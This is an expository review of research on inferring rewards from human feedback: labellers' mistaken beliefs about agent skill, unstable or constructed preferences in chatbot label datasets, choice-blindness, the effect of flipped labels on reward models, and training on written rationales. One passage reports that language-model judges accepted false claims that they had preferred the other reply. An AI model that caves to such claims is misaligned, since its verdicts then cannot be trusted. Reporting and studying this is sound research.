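False beliefs about an agent distort the rewards inferred from people's behavior only if they affect what people do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulations of people who underestimate how often an agent slips in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred rewards depended less on the size of their mistake than on how much it changed their actions.

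### An agent that will not play perfectly

A labeller may understand the world and still be wrong about the agent's skill. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The safe branch is worth 0, and the risky branch pays +10 if the agent succeeds and −10 if it fails. A labeller who assumes perfect play values the risky branch at 10, so she will almost always prefer a clip in which the agent enters it. If the agent succeeds only 40% of the time, the branch is really worth

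0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

and a labeller who knew this would prefer that clip only 12% of the time. Dandekar and colleagues use a risky branch like this one to show why the regret model's assumption of perfect play can be a bad guide for labellers as well as a bad description of them. Training on the first labeller's preferences teaches the agent to take a gamble that it usually loses.

The labeller's opinion of the agent matters because she has to judge the fork before anyone knows the result. It would matter much less if the clips ran to the end. She would see some games end in +10 and others in −10, and would only have to prefer winning. The agent could then learn by trial and error that it loses too often on the risky branch.

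Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm such beliefs can do. If δ (delta) measures the mismatch between the labeller's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the final policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

With a δ of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the limit is 10. Dividing by 1 − γ is the same as adding up an error of δ at every future step, with later steps counting for less. A limit of 10 rules nothing out if the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, because no policy can then earn a discounted total of more than 10. A δ of 0.05 would give a more informative limit of 0.5, but a developer would have to know how wrong her labellers are to calculate the limit.

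In simulated grid worlds, the researchers varied how noisy the agent was and what the labeller assumed about it. Agents often earned less when the labeller assumed perfect play, but at a noise level of 0.1 that assumption gave the best result. The assumption should do little harm when an agent is nearly perfect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can expect 8 from the risky branch, so a labeller who thinks the branch is worth 10 makes the same choice as one who knows the true value. This doesn't explain why the false assumption did better than the true one. The result suggests that accurate beliefs are not always the most useful ones for training.

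Dandekar and colleagues used a driving study to test whether real people's beliefs affect their labels. They recruited 259 people, kept 146, and analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group saw a video of the agent driving safely, one saw it driving unsafely, and the third was a control. The preferences of the first two groups differed (p = 0.015), which supports the idea that people take the agent's ability into account.

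However, the result is fragile. Neither group differed significantly from the control, so it isn't clear which video changed people's minds, or whether each pushed them a little in opposite directions. The analysis also counted only answers that people were very confident about. If a video changed which comparisons people felt confident about, which it might have, the groups would differ partly because their counted answers were to different comparisons.

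### Telling labellers, and showing them

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's limits and showing them how it currently behaves, but they did not test whether either step trains a better agent. Gong and Zhang had already described the first remedy as the simplest, in which a developer tells people about their mistake "and hope[s] that it would work".

The best evidence that telling people makes a difference comes from a randomised trial with 211 participants, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026). Participants helped plan a route for an elf called Elfie, who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The goal stayed the same throughout, but half of the participants read that the ground was stable, and the other half read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes.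 They then compared routes, dragged parts of a route to correct it, and placed obstacles to stop Elfie and make her replan. They never saw her walk, so they could not check what they had read.

In all three kinds of feedback, people who read that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The difference was large, about one standard deviation. It appeared whether the pictures showed dry grass or ice, so a sentence or two could outweigh what the ground looked like. An algorithm that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly would have concluded that some people preferred longer routes, and switching from comparisons to corrections would not have prevented this mistake.

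Shaheen and colleagues also measured how likely people thought Elfie was to slip. These ratings accounted for roughly half of the difference on grass and a third on ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or people may have taken the warning as a hint about which route the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of recommending a route, but the message was not neutral because it began with "BE CAREFUL!"

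The trial shows that information changes feedback, even when the information is false. A developer who overstates an agent's skill will therefore get worse labels, and labellers cannot easily check the claim.

The driving study suggests that even one video of the agent at work can make a difference, and showing the agent might seem more trustworthy than describing it. But Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try the action that would prove them wrong. Somebody who believes the edge is slippery will keep steering Elfie away from it and never see that Elfie would have been fine.

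Designers must also choose whether to show labellers the agent's current ability or the ability it may reach later. An agent that succeeds on 40% of its attempts today may succeed on 80% after more practice, which would make the risky branch worth 6. Labellers who have seen only its current behaviour will teach it to avoid the branch, and it may then never get that practice. If they expect it to improve, they will send it there sooner, but it will lose more in the meantime. Knowing the agent's present limits isn't enough to decide which is better, because that also depends on how fast it learns and how much harm a failure does. Failures do little harm in a simulated grid world but may be unacceptable on a real road.

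In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan give the user's beliefs an even larger role, using them to define what it means for an objective to be wrongly specified. A user who writes "reach the cookie quickly" may have left out the holes because she assumed that Elfie would avoid them.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge clips so that their answers would fit the model an algorithm assumes. They taught participants how the delivery game awards points and then asked them to compare clips. Different groups received different kinds of help with judging by summed reward or by regret. The researchers tested whether the answers moved closer to the intended model than a control group's did, and whether an algorithm that assumed this model learned better rewards from them. For the second test, they counted how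 often the learned rewards led to near-optimal play, defined as at least 90% of the way from random to perfect play.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score | 39–43 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work out the score | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | No, they got worse |
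| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, tested in another | 10 | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing participants the scores had a clear effect, although nobody told them to use the scores. This isn't a practical remedy, because a developer who could calculate the scores would already have the reward function. Teaching people to calculate them is more realistic, and it worked well in the game they had practised on. In a new game with a spaceship, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that participants were tired because regret is harder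 to calculate. They also note that untrained people already judged more by regret than the trained group judged by summed reward, so there was less room for improvement.

Changing the question takes the least effort of the methods. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards summed reward, and asking which reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In the game with chance, the vehicle could enter tunnels that took it to a random place. For this game, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would judge by the change in expected return. Their answers moved significantly towards regret instead, which suggests that people may not understand a question the way its author intended.

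The last two columns of the table sometimes differ. Teaching summed reward made people's answers fit the model better, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model, because summed reward can leave the true rewards undetermined even when people follow it. In the spaceship game, training in regret improved the learned rewards without a detectable change in the answers, which is harder to explain. With 10 people in a group, one or two unusual participants could produce this result. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, is the most convincing.

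### Measuring a preference or changing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how a person expresses her reward function but not the function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because all the participants had learned the same point values, and the researchers in effect only told them what to calculate from those values. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how the methods would affect somebody who had her own wishes and no list of point values.

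If a rater already knows what she wants, a clearer question should measure the same preference more exactly. For example, whether a lottery ticket won and whether it was wise to buy it are different questions, and she can answer both truthfully. A developer who knows which one she answered can interpret her label correctly.

A constructed preference may change with the question. Someone who has never considered how a delivery vehicle should drive might prefer risky routes when asked about outcomes and careful ones when asked about decisions. Her answers would fit the intended model both times, so a better fit is no evidence that the preference existed before the question.

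Training a person to judge by summed reward can also make her leave out something she cares about. Suppose a passenger dislikes near misses, even when the car arrives on time. Asked only which ride she prefers, she would choose a calm ride over a faster one with a near miss. After learning to add up journey time and damage, she might choose the faster ride, because a near miss adds nothing to either total. Her labels would then fit the summed-reward model better, but the car would learn to drive in a way that frightens her.

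A developer could check whether teaching people how to label changed the preferences they reported by asking them to judge the finished agent over complete journeys, without a formula to follow. If they like it less than an agent trained on labels from people who weren't taught, the teaching probably did change what they said they wanted. In the delivery game, the researchers could instead check the result against point values they had chosen themselves.

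For chatbots, the choice between these models has mattered less so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a reply as a single step, in which case the differences between the models largely disappear. The differences return when a reply is the first step of a longer exchange. If the tenant asks for a letter to her landlord, the chatbot might first ask when her lease ends. A labeller who prefers that question to a finished draft is relying on the chatbot to make good use of the tenant's answer.

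## Whether labels on chatbot answers record real preferences, 2022 to 2026

A labeller who prefers a clarifying question to a finished draft has a preference, even if it depends on what she expects the chatbot to do next. Another labeller may have no opinion about either reply until asked for one, or may form an opinion that a different question would have changed. Survey researchers and psychologists knew of both problems decades before anyone collected labels on chatbots. Researchers have begun to look for them in chatbot data since 2022, when Anthropic, an AI company, published a large set of such labels.

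### Answers without opinions, and prices that contradict choices

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in different years. Their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and answered anyway. People may give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an answer can change a survey's results a lot.

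Later researchers found that only about half of the public gives the same answer in two interviews a few months apart, but they didn't all conclude that the other half had no views. A person may hold several conflicting views on a question and answer from whichever comes to mind. Her answer then reflects some of what she cares about, though she might answer differently another day.

Psychologists found a more orderly kind of inconsistency in gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was more likely to win and the other had a bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give an example of such a pair:

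- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1
- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50

The two bets are worth nearly the same on average, $3.85 for the first and about $3.93 for the second. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting down, whereas their choices depend more on the chance of winning.

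In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. Each time, he had bid 400 points for it, its full prize, but he had bid 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier bet. He said he was satisfied with his answers. If his bids were what the bets were worth to him, somebody could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, exchange it for the safer one, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

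In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the effect isn't limited to students playing for points. Slovic argued in a 1995 article that people often have no complete ranking of their options, and construct a preference from whatever seems relevant when asked.

The student made the same choice every time, so he would have passed a simple test of consistency. The problem showed only when his choices were compared with his prices. Similarly, a labeller may weigh qualities differently when she scores replies one at a time than when she chooses between two, and repeating either task would not reveal the difference. The parallel is loose, because a prize in dollars is an obvious starting point for setting a price in dollars, and a chatbot's reply has no equally obvious starting point for a score.

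### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this older research to chatbot labels. They divide responses into four types, which they treat as points on a scale from no information about a person's values to a great deal.

| Type | What produces it | Typical sign | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Very different scores for the same simple item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
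| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out | Different scores when only the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or the task | Scores that make no sense, such as a high one for a reply that just repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not a settled one | Similar answers at different times and in different wordings | Train on it |

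They propose four tests of consistency: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to different items that concern the same value. None of these detects that labellers define "helpful" differently if each applies their own definition consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a related task, in which people rated how similar two chatbot responses were. Each person's ratings were very stable when they saw a pair again, much later and in reverse order, but people agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

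The scheme also does not obviously cover labellers who have a preference but deliberately report something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a learning system.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider labels sound when labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many ordinary labelling tasks come close to meeting these conditions. Agreement between labellers can be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about judgements of political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

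They also accept that a weak preference can still be useful. If a labeller chooses reply A in 75% of the contexts in which she sees the pair, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference for A. But a labeller who always chose the first reply would leave the same record if A came first in three out of four contexts.

Labellers who disagree may each have a real preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of the examples in the HelpSteer2 dataset, labellers favoured different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. A developer who discards these examples as noise could be discarding clear evidence of what people want.

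### The same reply, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in the PRISM dataset by searching for pairs of nearly identical material that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs. This count overstates the inconsistency, because their own filtering shows that only 65 of the 136 involved the same prompt and the same reply. Nearly all the others were different replies to one prompt, which the sliders were meant to let people score differently.

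They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which they selected by how similar the prompts were. PRISM participants usually saw several replies to each prompt, so much of what they count as inconsistency may be people liking one reply more than another.

The best evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The two scores were 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

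- They called 25 of them non-attitudes. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- They called 14 constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
- They called four measurement artifacts. One person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the question.
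- They called one a genuine but unsettled preference, for scores of 63 and 85 on a reply that agreed with a political opinion.

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result is nearly true by definition, because they used that label when they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about a case. They say their labels are interpretations and that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they examined only the inconsistent cases.

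Some of the 44 may have an ordinary explanation. After the first turn, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two replies sampled from the same model, and for a short message these could have been identical. A participant who saw the same text twice might have scored one copy higher just to pick it and move on. Context could also affect the scores. "You're welcome!" may deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice, and a greeting may look worse next to three better ones.

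### Harm ratings, and what filtering did to them

The other dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests to a chatbot, not of its replies. Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. An AI model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the team chose 64% of the final set from the middle three levels, where people disagree most.

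Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that differed in wording. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Wording mattered least for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

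A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. In one pair about finding security flaws in software, the first version rules out exploiting the flaws, while the second asks for "detailed steps" without that restriction. A rater who finds the second more harmful may have noticed a real difference between the two.

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent people raises the average harm rating. The researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variation in the person's ratings within the theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings within the theme were as scattered as a random selection. People below the median ratio, the more consistent half, rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than those above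 it.

The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, however, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on only 17 of 150 requests, or 11%. Panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11 requests. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons. Both the 11% and the 18.6% would probably be lower in a dataset with fewer borderline requests, since verdicts on those are the easiest to change.

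The ratio also probably does not measure whether preferences are real. The requests within a theme differ in harmfulness by design. A rater who scores every request about self-harm near 100 will have a low ratio and count as consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions will have a higher ratio. Removing the second rater makes the panel stricter, which could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher, but it does not clearly make the panel's preferences more genuine.

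Other results suggest that the ratings contain plenty of real opinion. Most people's ratios were below 1. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted a person's harm ratings better when the researchers adapted them to that person, which should not help if the ratings were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. In one version of their paper, they say that annotations often fail to reflect genuine preferences. In the conference listing, which has another title, they say only that the assumption that annotations reflect such preferences "warrants systematic examination", and their evidence supports this milder claim better.

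### Asking again three days later

The most direct check is to show people the same two replies again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this, from a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

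| First judgement | Chose the same reply again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few people, the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The figures are also less bad than they look, because participants could call two replies "about the same", and if they did so the second time, the researchers counted it as a failure to repeat the choice. Someone answering at random would therefore have matched on fewer than half of the pairs.

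Leaving ties aside, people's two choices would match 68% of the time if each person had a stable preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time. They would report it correctly on both occasions 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly on both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But we would also see 68% if people had firm preferences on half the pairs and were much closer to guessing on the rest. Repeating each pair more times would help distinguish these two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

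### Explaining a reply they had rejected

In 2026, researchers carried the choice-blindness method over to chatbot labels. They recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. A trial went as follows:

1. The participant read a conversation with two possible replies side by side and selected the better one.
2. After 0.8 seconds, a new page displayed a single reply and stated that it was the one she had selected.
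3. She typed a reason for her choice. Copying and pasting did not work, and the page rejected very short answers.

On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the reply she had rejected. She also wrote reasons on six trials without a swap. Across 200 swaps, participants said something was wrong only 18 times, or 9%.

The researchers then used AI models to trace what each of the 200 explanations was about, and checked the results by hand.

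| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply she had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the reply she had really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the reply on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a reason too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The second row changes how to read the 91% of swaps that went undetected. One participant praised a reply for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, but only the reply she had originally chosen contained that detail. She evidently remembered it and may not have read the new page. In the 111 cases where the researchers could trace a reason and the participant had not objected, the reason fitted the original choice 69 times. Those 69 reasons may be quite accurate. The clear confabulations are among the other 42, which fitted the substituted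 reply, though some of those participants may have noticed the swap and gone along with it.

The researchers counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the reply wasn't the one she had chosen. Many people in the Tübingen experiments noticed swaps without saying so, and an online worker has even less reason to complain about what looks like a faulty web page. Some swaps may also have been hard to notice, because the researchers excluded only pairs of replies with almost identical wording.

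The researchers conclude that the context in which people give feedback shapes the signal that enters RLHF. Their swap can't show this for the label itself, because the participant had already chosen when the page changed, and all 200 original labels correctly recorded her clicks. The experiment didn't alter the question before she answered it, as a different order or wording would have done.

The swap is more relevant to anything a project collects after a labeller has chosen. A labeller who sees a wrong record of her choice probably won't report it, so asking her to confirm the record is a poor check. A project that wants to use her reasons could keep both replies on the screen while she writes them, or ask her to quote the words she liked.

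The evidence on whether the original label recorded a real preference is only indirect. A person who can't tell which reply she picked a second ago may not have cared much about the choice, or may have stopped thinking about it after clicking.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

The same project tested what would happen if many labels really were wrong. The researchers took 160,800 labelled pairs from Anthropic's dataset, reversed the labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result, using one language model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion. On 8,552 new pairs, they measured how often each reward model scored the human-preferred reply higher (its accuracy) and the average gap between its two scores.

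Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this, because random errors shrink the gap between two replies but keep their order. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer reply A to reply B, and a fifth of all labels are then flipped at random. Of every 100 labels, 64 of the 80 for A stay and 4 of the 20 for B switch to A, so 68 favour A. The gap fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75.

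| Labels flipped | Example: labels favouring A | Example: fitted gap | Experiment: fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Under this formula the gap should halve by the time 25% of labels have flipped, and sooner for pairs with a large gap. The larger model's average gap halved only after more labels than that had flipped, so it must also have depended on something else, perhaps how closely the model had fitted the labels.

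Shrinking the gaps between rewards also makes the order of the replies less reliable, because chance can reverse a small gap more easily. A developer could correct gaps that had all shrunk by the same factor by multiplying the rewards by a constant, but this wouldn't correct the order. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models reversed their ranking of 20% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The scores also followed the length of the reply more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.29.

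To test the effect on a chatbot's answers, the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With half the labels flipped, this worked no better than picking a reply at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. But the more replies there were to choose from, the higher the faulty reward model scored the one it picked, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

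Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. People probably make more of them on close pairs, as the retest hints, and this does a different kind of damage. Suppose half of the comparisons are clear, with 95% of labellers on one side, and half are close, with 60% on one side. Flipping 20% of labels in each group gives these fitted gaps:

| | Clear pairs | Close pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
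| No flips | 2.94 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| 20% of labels flipped in both groups | 1.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| The same number of flips, all on close pairs | 2.94 | 0.08 | 1.51 |

In the last row, the average gap looks normal, but the preference on close pairs has almost disappeared. If more than half of the labels on those pairs flipped, that preference would reverse. So although the average gap revealed random flips that accuracy did not, it could still fail to reveal flips concentrated on close pairs.

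A label that fails to record which of two nearly equal replies is better does little harm. It does more harm when the replies only seem close because the better one's advantage is hard to see. Systematic errors, such as picking the longer reply when in doubt, are worse still because the reward model learns them.

The researchers flipped their labels on purpose, so none of these results, including the 91% of swaps that participants let pass, shows how many labels are wrong in real datasets.

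### AI judges in place of labellers

Developers can avoid human inconsistency by having a language model judge the replies. The same researchers tested 15 models as judges, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Each judge compared 200 pairs of replies and gave its reasons. The researchers then told each judge, wrongly, that it had preferred the other reply. The judges accepted this in 0% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers deleted the reasons from the conversation but left the verdict, some judges that had almost never accepted the false statement accepted it more than half the time. When the researchers instead described the verdict correctly but said that the other reply was much better, the judges nearly always agreed.

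This is a reason not to argue with an AI judge, and not to trust its answer when someone asks whether it is sure. It matters less in ordinary labelling, where the judge gives one verdict and nobody replies.

A more persistent problem is that a judge's scores may not match the preferences of the people it replaces. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the human ones in PRISM. Participants scored the replies they chose 28 points higher than the others, while the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because in PRISM's opening turn the participant's highest score determines the choice, which makes a large gap in her own scores likely. Another person scoring the same replies would probably also show a smaller gap.

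*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a fairer test, using 291 pairs for which people had said that one reply was much better. A language model with access to the user's personal details picked the same reply 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised reply much more often than the users did. A small reward model trained on other participants' choices matched the users' choices 72.8% of the time. It could not have done so well if those labels had been mostly non-attitudes, because random answers from one group don't help to predict the choices of another. It may still have learned shared habits, such as a liking for a certain layout, that the participants would not defend if someone pointed them out.

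## Training on the reasons people give, 1991 to 2026

Asking people for reasons is one way to find out whether they would defend their choices. A labeller's reason can soundly justify a choice even if it doesn't explain why they made it, and a model that learns from a sound justification can write better replies. Written reasons can therefore be useful training data even if people are often wrong about why they chose as they did.

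Justifications are weak in a different way, because they tend to favour whatever the labeller has already picked. She can say something true in favour of the worse of two letters and leave out its mistakes. A reader can check whether her statements are true, but this won't reveal what she left out. In the choice-blindness experiment with chatbot replies, some people even justified replies they had rejected. Having to give a reason may also change which letter she picks, and therefore the label.

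### When giving reasons changes the choice

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who did not. In Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version of the experiment, the written reasons are thrown away, and a second experimenter, who doesn't know which group each participant was in, collects anonymous ratings, so participants have little reason to match their ratings to what they wrote just to look consistent.

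In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

Experts are a questionable standard for taste, because someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and ran another experiment, this time measuring people's own later satisfaction. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half wrote down why they liked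 or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and was unexpectedly told she could take one home, which she chose while alone in the room. About 25 days later, a caller asked 40 of them whether they still had the poster, had hung it and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for.

| | Gave reasons | Wrote about other things |
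|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Monet (1 to 9) | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average rating of a cartoon of animals in a balloon | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Took home a painting | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Later satisfaction (0 is average) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think that the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. Students gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, and their ratings then closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Their usual taste presumably returned once they had hung the poster and no longer had to give reasons.

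If that is right, the disappointed students should be those the exercise led to take a humorous poster. But students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than students in the control group who took one (−0.11 against 0.27, after adjusting for how much they had liked the poster at first). The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. Giving reasons also seemed to do less harm to students who had taken more art courses, though the evidence was weak. Most of the supporting studies Wilson and colleagues cite come from their own research group.

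They did not expect the same result for everything people choose. People have few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and those are probably the real ones. In a letter to a landlord, a wrong notice period is easier to point out than an awkward tone. Asking a labeller for reasons might improve her choice by making her look up the notice period, but it might also make her undervalue the tone. Ghafouri and colleagues say that when a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, people judge it by whichever quality stands out, and a box asking for reasons could change which one does.

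The students wrote their reasons before choosing, whereas many labellers write theirs afterwards. A reason written afterwards can't change the choice already made, but a labeller who knows she will have to give one may pick the reply that she will find easier to defend. A project could test this by randomly assigning labellers to give reasons before choosing, afterwards or not at all, and comparing their labels. To learn which labels were better, it could ask the same people a few weeks later which replies they would rather have received.

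### Critiques, rationales and rubrics

Models can learn to criticise and revise answers from critiques that people write. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had labellers write 50 to 250 words on how helpful a reply was, and had other people edit the reply to address the criticism. They trained one model to produce the critique from the prompt and reply, and another to produce the edited reply from the prompt, reply and critiques. Using both models to revise Llama 3.3's answers raised its score on Arena Hard, an automatic test with difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model's score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0.

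To find out how much the critiques contributed, they trained another editing model on the same edits but without the critiques. The model with critiques scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, while the one without them scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers. On a test with easy prompts, the model without critiques did better (67.4 against 64.4). The margins of error for the two Arena Hard scores overlap, so this is only moderate evidence that critiques help with hard questions.

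None of this requires the labeller to know why she liked or disliked a reply. A comment such as "The notice period is wrong" helps the editing model if it is true. Praise is less useful here. Wang and colleagues found that many of the trained model's critiques only described a reply's quality, and about two in ten contained something to act on. When they generated more critiques and selected those containing words such as "lack" and "improve", the stronger model's score rose from 87.0 to 89.0.

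A rationale is a written reason attached to a preference label. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added rationales to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their training minimises

loss = −log P(label) − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt, both replies and the label)

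where γ (gamma) sets how much the rationale counts. At zero, this is ordinary DPO. The second term rewards the model for writing the rationale after it has learned which reply won, so the model never has to work out the winner from the rationale. But one network does both jobs, and learning to write "it is more concise" can change what it learns from the label.

With rationales, 3,000 examples were enough for the model to beat its starting version about 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO needed 9,000. On one dataset, the model trained on labels alone wrote answers more than five times as long as those of the model trained with rationales, even though the preferred replies in that dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Just and colleagues observe that answers became much shorter when rationales mentioned conciseness, so the rationales seem to have indicated which difference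 between the replies the model should learn.

Training on bad rationales made models much worse. A model trained on rationales that the researchers had shuffled between examples lost 99% of comparisons with one trained on the originals, and a model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed lost 87%. Shuffling is a harsh test because it also teaches the model to write things unrelated to the question.

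However, language models wrote all these rationales after reading which reply the labeller had chosen. The models had no access to the labeller's thinking, so the success of their rationales is no evidence that people know their own reasons. Newer projects do the same on a larger scale. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a model trained to write a justification for any given label. The developers used it to add rationales to a million examples, then trained a reward model on them.

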